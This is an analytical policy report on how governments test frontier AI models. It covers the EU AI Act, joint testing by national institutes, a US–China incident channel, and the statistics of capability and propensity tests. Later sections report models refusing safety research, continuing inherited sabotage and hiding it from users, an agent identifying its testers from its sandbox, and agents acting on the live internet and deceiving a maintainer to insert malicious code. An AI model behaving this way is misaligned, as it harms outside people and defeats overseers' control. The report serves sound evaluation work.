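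The Act also does not require the Commission's approval before a release. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* notes that companies do not have to submit their models for government review before launch. Under the code, developers normally have to give the AI Office the model report only by the time the model goes on the market, and in some cases they can deliver it a few weeks later. The office may therefore read about a serious risk when millions of people are already using the model.

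Defenders of the Act can point out that the office learns from early notifications which models are coming, and that a developer can withdraw a closed model within hours. Approval before release would also require an agency that can test every advanced model quickly. The AI Office has about 40 people in its safety unit, so it would probably cause long delays. These are good reasons not to require approval for every advanced model, but weaker reasons against letting the office briefly delay a release when the developer's own tests have found something alarming.

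### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the inquiry as a test of that question. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce the risks that may come from a model's "development", which is hard to do if the duty begins only at release.

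The Commission says the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large training run that creates it. Regnier added that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, disagree, saying that current rules do not apply to the research, testing or development phase and leave Europeans "unprotected". The powers Benifei praises concern dangerous models that developers have placed on the EU market, so his praise does not necessarily contradict this criticism.

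Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, which normally begins to apply when someone sells the product or puts it into service. Rules for cars on sale, for example, mostly don't cover a prototype that crashes on a private track. The comparison fails if the prototype breaks through the fence, which is roughly what the agents did at Hugging Face. The Act's exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions", but lawmakers had planned trials in mind rather than escapes.

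The Commission's reading fits the Act's purpose better, because a rule against loss of control would achieve little if it ignored the period when developers know least about a model. The critics have the stronger argument about the wording, since Article 2 explicitly mentions testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could avoid this problem by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. It would then judge how the company carried out its duties as a developer, and would not have to show that the escaped model itself was on the market.

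A company can also keep a model out of Europe. The EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos because of American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express. The AI Act doesn't solve this problem, because the Commission, like the British government, could only threaten the company's other business. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably lead to a dispute with his administration. If the Commission fines either company, the Court of Justice may have to decide how much of a developer's testing the Act covers.

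## Other national institutes and joint testing

Countries such as Kenya and Singapore have no frontier developers of their own to regulate, and they can't credibly threaten to shut a developer out of one of the world's largest markets, as the EU can. Supporters of joint testing argue that such countries should pool their testers and agree on common methods. Nine countries and the EU already do some of this through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES).

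### The case for pooling tests

Good tests are expensive to prepare. For a 2025 exercise on AI agents, the network's members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 simulated software tools from English into eight languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). Each institute that scored the results handled one to three languages, and few governments would have paid to cover all of the languages themselves.

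The languages matter because companies sell the same model worldwide, but its refusals may be weaker in some languages. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data, and says that standard safety tests rarely look for this. A fraudster working in Kiswahili could therefore find a weakness that testers in London missed.

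A joint result is also harder to dismiss as the view of one government. If only American agencies had tested an American model, a South Korean minister might wonder whether they had played down its faults to protect exports. In September, the White House asked for first access to new models, which gave smaller countries another reason not to rely on a single tester.

However, pooling does little to improve access to models. If no member can see a model before its release, working together doesn't let the institutes test it any earlier.

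### Seven national institutes

None of the seven institutes in the table has a public record of pre-deployment testing comparable to AISI's. For the six that belong to the network, the table mainly lists their documented roles in joint exercises, so it may leave out unpublished work.

| Country | What its institute has worked on | Law on frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Safety in Japanese; checks on other testers' scoring | AI Promotion Act of 2025, which has no penalties |
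| South Korea | Safety in Korean; how a model's size and settings affect its safety | AI Basic Act |
| Singapore | Fraud and data leaks by AI agents; tests of whole AI systems | Voluntary guidance and general laws |
| Canada | Safety in Farsi and Cantonese; analysis of cyber tests | Voluntary guidance and general laws |
| France | Safety in French; alternative ways of scoring agents | EU AI Act, under the AI Office |
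| Australia | Agents' hacking skills | Voluntary guidance and general laws |
| India | University projects on subjects such as bias and deepfakes; not a network member | Voluntary guidance and general laws |

South Korea has the strictest law of the seven after France. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is negligible for a large developer, so the order matters more than the fine.

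Several of these institutes draw on outside expertise. Australia's uses Data61, part of the national science agency CSIRO, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). France's institute, INESIA, recommends that testers who are short of time, computing power and access start by identifying the decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

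### What the network can decide

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name around the time of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year, and now concentrates on the science of evaluation. NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

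The network mainly produces guidance. Members completed their first best-practice document in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and use software to grade the answers. It explains how to choose a benchmark, elicit a model's abilities and find faults in the test. It also tells evaluators to compare automatic grades with human ones on a representative sample.

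The guidance does not cover propensity tests, attacks on safeguards or tests of agents, the tests most relevant to misalignment and loss of control. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so the members have agreed on how to produce some kinds of score but not on what score would be too high. They plan to work on agents next.

Members don't have to act on joint results. If the network found that a model leaked passwords in every language it tested, Australia could still allow its sale, and Canada could still buy it for its ministries. A stronger network would need a treaty, or at least a promise by each government to respond publicly to serious findings. Countries might then be less willing to join, and the US, which rejects international regulation of AI, would probably leave.

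### What the third exercise found

The network has published three joint exercises. The first was a pilot in 2024, and the second tested models' refusals in languages such as Cantonese, Malay and Telugu. The third and latest, from July 2025, tested agents. The US did not take part in the second or third, although the third used an American version of one benchmark.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two unnamed models, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B), on 156 tasks each in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. Others were innocent requests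 that needed care, such as posting tweets from a file when one of them contained a password.

Model A passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, with a range of 33 to 57 per cent across languages. Model B averaged 23 per cent, with a range of 14 to 35. The best pass rates in the previous exercise, which tested conversation, were about 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough, but Seah and colleagues think it suggests that safety is harder to achieve in agents than in chatbots.

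An agent could fail by doing harm, by refusing an innocent request, or sometimes by being unable to operate its tools. On sensitive information, Model B scored 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian testers suspected that it was worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi rather than more careful. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

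The testers also disagreed about whether it was harmful to unblock a website, or to send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some gave almost every case a pass or a fail, while others more readily marked difficult cases "not applicable". Suppose two testers agree that an agent passed 60 of its 156 tasks, but the first also passes 16 borderline cases that the second marks "not applicable". Because the pass rate is a share of all tasks, the first tester would report 49 per cent and the second 38 per cent for the same behaviour.

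Two other AI models also judged the results. Depending on the judge and the language, they disagreed with the human testers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, and they were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent started on a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it, but some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A government that relied on them to save money could therefore be misled most in the languages where it has the fewest human testers.

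Britain led the other strand, on hacking. AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia gave two open-weight models 119 security puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool made no significant difference. But raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from the lowest to the highest setting cut one model's average score on the easier puzzles by about 39 per cent. The report's analysis and summary differ on which model this was.

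Some failures may have been the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of a faulty test environment in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name. Two competent agencies could therefore test the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is, which is a good argument for common methods.

The exercise provides less support for the claim that joint results don't depend on one government. Adan and colleagues found that the lead institutes also ran the models in all three exercises. In the third, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them, but Singapore ran them on its own platform, and it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone. Canada has no documented role in running models either, so money doesn't fully explain which institutes ran them. There were some independent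 checks. Australia, Japan and South Korea reviewed Singapore's scoring in English, and France and South Korea ran their own variations. Adan and colleagues propose that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

The report does not name the models, so governments would have found it difficult to act on these results. That was reasonable for an exercise meant to improve methods, but it means the network has so far evaluated its testing methods more than it has evaluated any particular product.

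### Who tests models in China

China is not a member of the network. Its closest equivalent to AISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a coalition that several universities and state-backed institutes formed in 2025. Because it is a coalition, it is harder to tell than with AISI who speaks for it or what it tests as a group.

One of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has published tests that resemble AISI's. In July 2025 the laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which treats loss of control as a major risk alongside misuse. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models for self-replication, deception and hacking, among other risks.

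The Chinese government's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from September 2025, warns that advanced systems could escape human control and makes preventing this one of its principles, but it is not legally binding. Binding rules require many public chatbots to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. The assessment mainly concerns what the chatbot says, including on political subjects. China therefore has a mandatory check before release, which Britain and the US lack, but it probably does not cover the risks that worry AISI most.

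Public information does not show whether Chinese agencies secretly test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities, get versions without safeguards, or would delay a model that resisted shutdown. Foreign governments can test Chinese open-weight models themselves, as CAISI does, but these tests don't reveal what Chinese officials know about companies' closed models.

### The US–China channel on AI incidents

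On 25 September 2026, at the end of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "communication channel" with China for AI incidents. It also announced a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). InfoCom, a Greek technology news site, noted that the announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other.

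Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds for reporting an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber-attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese website and did no damage, the US government would have to report it under the first threshold but probably not under the second. The first would give earlier warning of a loss of control, but it would also require each government to admit embarrassing mistakes to its main rival more often.

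Triolo added that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The Super Intelligence Force's planned reporting system is not yet backed by law.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York on 10 November that the US and China were establishing the channel and expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). If this happens, the US will discuss pre-release testing with a country outside the network. But sharing methods is much easier than sharing results, which could reveal how far ahead or behind each side is.

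Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article does not mention a meeting of the AI dialogue or any use of the channel. By contrast, a trade board the two leaders had agreed on in May held its first meeting on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December. A shared definition of an incident and named officials to call would be better evidence of progress than another joint statement.

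## How well the tests measure dangerous capabilities

Every arrangement described so far depends on correctly measuring what a model can do. A minister who warns businesses about hacking relies on such measurements, as would an EU official who wanted to take a model off the market. The joint exercises showed that a wrong file name or a different setting can easily change a score. Even so, government testers can often show that a model has a dangerous capability, though it is much harder to show that it lacks one.

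### How testers build a capability test

A capability test uses a task that stands in for the real harm. AISI can't let a model attack a company, so it builds simulated networks, but a stand-in is never exact. NIST warns that claims about an AI system's abilities often don't match what the benchmark measured. A model that answers maths problems correctly, for example, may not be good at mathematical reasoning in general. Evaluators say a test has construct validity when what it measures closely matches the ability being claimed.

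Evaluators also need to compare a model's score with human performance. For AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), people with PhDs answered the same science questions as the models. For hacking tasks, AISI asked experts to estimate how long a skilled person would need. Estimates are much cheaper than timing real people, but they may be wrong. If experts say a task takes 20 hours and a good team would need only 10, a model that completes it will seem more capable than it is.

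The testers then have to draw out the model's full ability, usually by giving it a scaffold, which is software that lets it use tools and split a job into steps. In late 2024, according to AISI, the best scaffolds raised success rates on a public set of software tasks by almost 40 per cent over a basic one. A tester with only the basic scaffold would have badly underestimated what customers could do with the same model. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI couldn't tell whether scaffolds now matter less or the tasks have become too easy to show the difference.

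Safeguards can also distort the score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 45 of the other 60 correctly. It scores 45 per cent if the testers count refusals as failures and 75 per cent if they leave them out. Neither figure measures how it would have done on the 40 questions it refused, which may well be the most dangerous ones, so testers want a version that doesn't refuse.

Software can easily check whether a model found a piece of hidden text, but a page of laboratory instructions is harder to score. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI makes a similar distinction in its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, which work best on structured tasks with verifiable answers and less well when people are involved or the grading is subjective. This helps explain why the public evidence on hacking is better than the evidence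 on biological weapons.

### The simulated network attack

The most informative public result comes from a cyber range that AISI calls "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 runs, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

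By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer Mythos also completed "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 runs. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that no model had done this before. The April version had got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that range, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment.

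AISI also uses shorter security puzzles that each test one skill. No model could complete its expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time. The puzzle and range results support each other. A model might do well on puzzles because it had seen similar ones in training, but that would hardly be enough for it to complete a long attack on the range, where each step depends on the last.

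It is less clear how well the results apply to real networks. The ranges had no defenders and lacked security tools that many companies use, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

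Sceptics point out that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*. This is a good reason not to treat a simulated takeover as a forecast of damage. But it is weak evidence that the model lacks the skill, because the safeguards may have worked, or the people with access may not have wanted to attack anyone.

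### What ten runs can show

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer Mythos was twice as good as the April version, even though it finished the range twice as often. A model that would finish 45 per cent of runs if AISI could repeat the test indefinitely could easily finish three out of ten one month and six the next.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval suits small samples. For an observed rate p in n runs, its limits are:

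(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95 per cent confidence, z is 1.96. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, p is 0.3 and the formula gives 0.36 plus or minus 0.25, a range of about 11 to 60 per cent. The table shows the results for four models. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs.

| Model | Runs finished on "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
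| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos overlap a great deal. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison doesn't establish one either. If the 20 results, nine successes and 11 failures, were split at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by three or more successes about 37 per cent of the time. The runs on this range therefore don't prove that the newer version was better, although its success on Cooling Tower makes that likely.

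More runs would help, but they cost money. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. One way to save money is to do more runs only where the result is still uncertain. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that does this by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

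The April result was a poor basis for ranking models, but it was enough to justify warning businesses, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. At a true rate of 30 per cent, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time. Even at 11 per cent, the bottom of the interval, they would do so about 69 per cent of the time. A real defender might notice the first failed attempt and block the rest, which would make these figures too high.

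More runs on the same range also wouldn't show how the model would do on a different network. NIST's guidance on statistics separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. AISI could run "The Last Ones" a thousand times and know almost exactly how often a model succeeds on that network, but it would have to build more networks to learn about company networks in general.

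### Why a failure proves less than a success

A test usually gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes a simulated attack clearly has the ability, but one that fails might still succeed if somebody gave it better tools, cleverer prompts or more computing time.

Computing time has a particularly large effect on test scores. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. AISI and the security company Irregular had already found that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do in cyber tasks. Later work by AISI showed that raising the limit also changes how fast the most advanced models appear to be improving. A low limit can hide progress, because a new model that makes good use of extra time may look no better than its predecessor. Testers can reduce this problem by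 reporting scores at several budgets, as AISI did for "The Last Ones". A government can then consider which of those budgets a criminal gang or a hostile state could afford.

A test score is not always a lower bound on what a model can do. One exception is when the model cheats, and in July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer in a file that the testers left behind by mistake, its score overstates its hacking skill, so testers have to read the records of successful runs, not only count the successes. The other exception is that the bound holds only under the conditions of the test. A model that beats an undefended network 30 per cent of the time might beat a bank's network far less often.

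The simulated networks are easier than real ones, so they are better at ruling out a danger than at proving it. A model that repeatedly fails an easy attack, despite good tools and a generous budget, will probably fail a hard one. Developers can use this reasoning in a safety case, and in 2024 AISI published a template for arguing that a model lacks offensive cyber capabilities. But results from this range can no longer support that argument for models that can finish the range. To show that such a model is safe to release, a developer must rely much more on safeguards.

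### Self-replication

AISI reports that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Small samples are unlikely to explain an increase this large, and it is useful as an early warning.

AISI describes the tasks as simplified and cautions that its evaluations leave out some factors that determine a model's real-world impact, so a 60 per cent success rate on them does not mean that a model could escape onto the internet 60 per cent of the time. If copying itself in real conditions required five separate steps and a model had a 60 per cent chance at each, it would complete all five only about 8 per cent of the time. It might do better if it could retry a failed step, or worse if a cloud company noticed the first failure and closed its account.

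AISI had also seen no evidence by December 2025 that models try to replicate themselves spontaneously, but that doesn't show whether they could. The figures predate the much stronger models of 2026, so 60 per cent probably understates the skills of the best current ones.

### Chemistry and biology

AISI's biology and chemistry tests each contain more than 280 open-ended questions on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory techniques. PhD holders scored only 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Models overtook them in biology in early 2024 and in chemistry later that year. AISI reports that by the end of 2025 the best model was 60 per cent better than the PhD holders on the biology test.

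A score 60 per cent above 38 is only about 61 per cent, so the model still got roughly two answers in five wrong. A specialist could spot many of these mistakes, but a beginner might follow them. According to Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, today's benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively, and accuracy alone does not fully describe how a system behaves. Reliability matters particularly in a laboratory, where a beginner may be unable to tell which step went wrong.

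AISI has some evidence that is closer to practical work. In late 2024 it first saw models write experimental instructions that experts judged accurate, and laboratory work later confirmed that such instructions were feasible. By the end of 2025 the best models were up to 90 per cent better than experts at helping to troubleshoot failed experiments. But they still struggled with some longer tasks. In one genetic engineering exercise, they could find the material they needed in online databases but could not complete a design from start to finish.

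The newest American test in this field is DualChem, which CAISSI developed with the company Scale AI. It has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhDs checked them. When Scale tested about 30 frontier models, they averaged about 50 per cent correct answers, and the best got about 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

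Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train their models on them, which makes the scores more trustworthy. The company also found that models usually answered a question even when they had recognised that the answer could be misused, whether the risk was high or low. This finding is probably more useful to a developer than the accuracy figure because it shows a weakness in the models' safeguards. Scale has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells tests and hopes to build more for the government.

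### Measuring how much a model helps

Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, told FedScoop that the team wanted to study how much a model could help a novice, which testers call uplift. Question-and-answer tests measure uplift only indirectly, because a correct answer doesn't help a novice who could have found it in a textbook or can't put it into practice.

A human uplift study directly measures how much an AI system helps people do a task. It compares people who use the system with a "status quo", such as people who have only the internet (NAAIMES, 2026). The usual method is a randomised controlled trial (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*). Suppose testers randomly divide 100 novices into two groups of 50 and give both the same harmless laboratory task. If 30 people succeed with the model and 20 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. But the 95 per cent confidence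 interval runs from about 1 to 39 points, so even this fairly large trial could not distinguish a very small benefit from a large one.

Trials like this take a long time to organise, and developers may have replaced the model before the results arrive. Paskov and colleagues consider the basic methods well established but say researchers have paid too little attention to how those methods work with frontier AI. One difficulty is that search engines now give AI-written answers, so a comparison group with "only the internet" may be using AI too, which would make the new model's uplift look smaller.

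On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published a first draft of NIST guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI. Comments are open until 22 February. A common method would help, because two trials can reach different results just because they use different novices or comparison groups. Since the guidance is still a draft, officials reading an uplift result this winter will have to judge for themselves whether the study was sound.

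### CAISSI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published more about Chinese open-weight models than about the American models it tests before release. It tested DeepSeek models in 2025 and, according to NIST, evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Because the weights are open, other laboratories can download the model and check the results.

Britain's AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In July AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which trailed the leading American closed models. By then the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its own assessments.

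Comparisons like these are often more reliable than a single score, because many faults in a test, such as a range that is too easy, affect every model it covers, whether from DeepSeek or OpenAI. A comparison can still mislead if one model needs a different scaffold or more computing time to show its ability. CAISI also has a duty to promote American interests, so its findings about Chinese competitors are more convincing when a foreign institute reaches a similar result. Publishing the same tests for American models would help even more.

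### When a test becomes too easy

A test stops being informative once the best models can all pass it. If three models each finish a range in all ten runs, the testers can't tell which is the most dangerous or whether next year's model is any better. By May the newer Mythos had finished both of AISI's ranges in at least some runs. The ranges can still separate it from weaker models, but AISI expects ranges without defences to stop distinguishing between the strongest models. It is now building harder ranges, with active monitoring and a real-time response to intrusions.

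Models improve while testers are building new tests. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, a tester who spent a year designing a new cyber range would face models that could handle tasks almost six times as long. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

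Similarly, once every leading model outscores PhD holders on the science questions, a higher score is weak evidence that a beginner could do something harmful with the model's help. This is a good reason to spend less on new question sets and more on uplift studies, even though those studies are slow.

### What secret tests add

Classified tests can draw on knowledge that governments can't share, and developers can't easily train their models on them. The American benchmark for covered frontier models may well be better than any public one, but outsiders can't tell. If officials announced that a model had passed the threshold, outsiders couldn't check whether it had succeeded in 3 runs out of 10 or 30 out of 100, how much computing time it had, or whether its safeguards were on.

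American agencies could avoid much of this loss by publishing the number of runs and the computing budget, which wouldn't reveal any test questions. AISI already publishes how many times it normally runs each task and how human experts performed.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence would come from checking the tests against what happens later. Before a release, testers could record which tasks they think the model can't do. Six months later, they could look at what skilled users and independent researchers had done with it. If people had regularly used the model for tasks the testers thought it couldn't do, the tests would be missing too much for a government to rely on a failed test as evidence that a model lacks an ability. If such surprises were rare across several models, failed tests would deserve much more weight.

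Two agencies could also test the same model without seeing each other's methods, then compare results. Agreement would suggest that the score depends more on the model than on the testers, although both teams could still miss the same ability. For hacking, the next important result is how the best models do against ranges with active defences. In biology and chemistry, it would come from an uplift trial that uses a current model and a harmless task, with enough people to tell a small benefit from a large one.

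## How well the tests detect misalignment and the risk of losing control

Testers can find out whether a model can attack a network by telling it to attack one. To find out whether it would attack one without being told to, they have to give it other work and watch what it does. AISI has published several tests of this kind since late 2025, and some models did serious things in them that nobody had asked for. The tests are much worse at showing that a model can be trusted, mainly because some newer models often recognise that they are being tested.

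### Why realism matters more than in a capability test

Knowing about a capability test usually doesn't distort a model's results much, since it doesn't give the model new skills. The exception is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting it.

A propensity test is much more sensitive to how testers set it up. If the instructions hint at an attack, the test measures obedience. If the setting looks fake, the model may behave better than usual because it suspects it is being tested, or worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

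Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026, AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

The result also depends on which situations the testers choose. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30 per cent of difficult hacking exercises and never in other work, and one in 1,000 of its real jobs resembles those exercises. It would misbehave in 0.03 per cent of its real jobs, or 300 in every million. The 30 per cent figure would be correct only for that kind of exercise.

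### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies use models to help with research, including research on making later models safe. A model that did this work badly could make later models less safe without anyone noticing.

AISI shared early results on this risk in November 2025 and described its methods more fully in an April 2026 case study. It tested four models as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company, and varied the purpose of the research and whether the work threatened to replace the model. It found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 frequently refused to help with safety research. They cited concerns about the research's direction and scope, and about involvement in their own training.

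An open refusal is less worrying than sabotage, because the researcher can see it and get the work done another way. But when a model refuses a task, the test can't show whether the model would have sabotaged the task if it had accepted.

That gap had almost closed by the next round, described in AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. AISI tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios. The models had to complete whole research tasks without supervision. The two newest models almost never refused, and none of the four sabotaged the work on its own initiative. The AI graders flagged some cases, but AISI reviewed these by hand and concluded that they were grading errors.

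AISI also started some runs partway through a sabotage attempt. A separate model had produced the earlier reasoning and actions, and the model under test then took over and could either point out the problem and correct it or carry on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of these runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on, what it told the user didn't match its reasoning 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A tester who saw only the finished work would have missed much of this. AISI doesn't know what causes the difference between the models.

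The continuation results are less direct evidence than the others, because a model may never inherit a half-finished sabotage attempt in practice, though it could at a company where several models share the same work. AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations its tests don't cover, but nobody has established this.

### AISI's own incident in July 2026

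In December 2025 the UK government said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. Seven months later, AISI found such behaviour by accident while testing hacking skills.

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of these runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

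Mythos 5 therefore misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and Sol in one of its 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave again. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online for them. Because the runs were not independent, the usual confidence intervals would be misleading.

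AISI accepts that its own choices helped to cause the incident:

- It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would.
- It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.
- It had not specifically told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed telling.
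- In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

In some runs, an agent misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended. A near-impossible task plausibly pushes a model towards forbidden solutions, but that doesn't seem to explain these runs.

Observers disagreed about how much the incident revealed. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian non-profit, thought the model had apparently been aware that its target was a real person. He concluded that Anthropic controls its models less well than it believes, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, a Russian account partly based on Reuters. AISI said in its technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison, that it was uncertain how far Mythos 5 recognised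 that it was acting against real people. OpenAI said that its model's two actions amounted to going online in ways its instructions prohibited.

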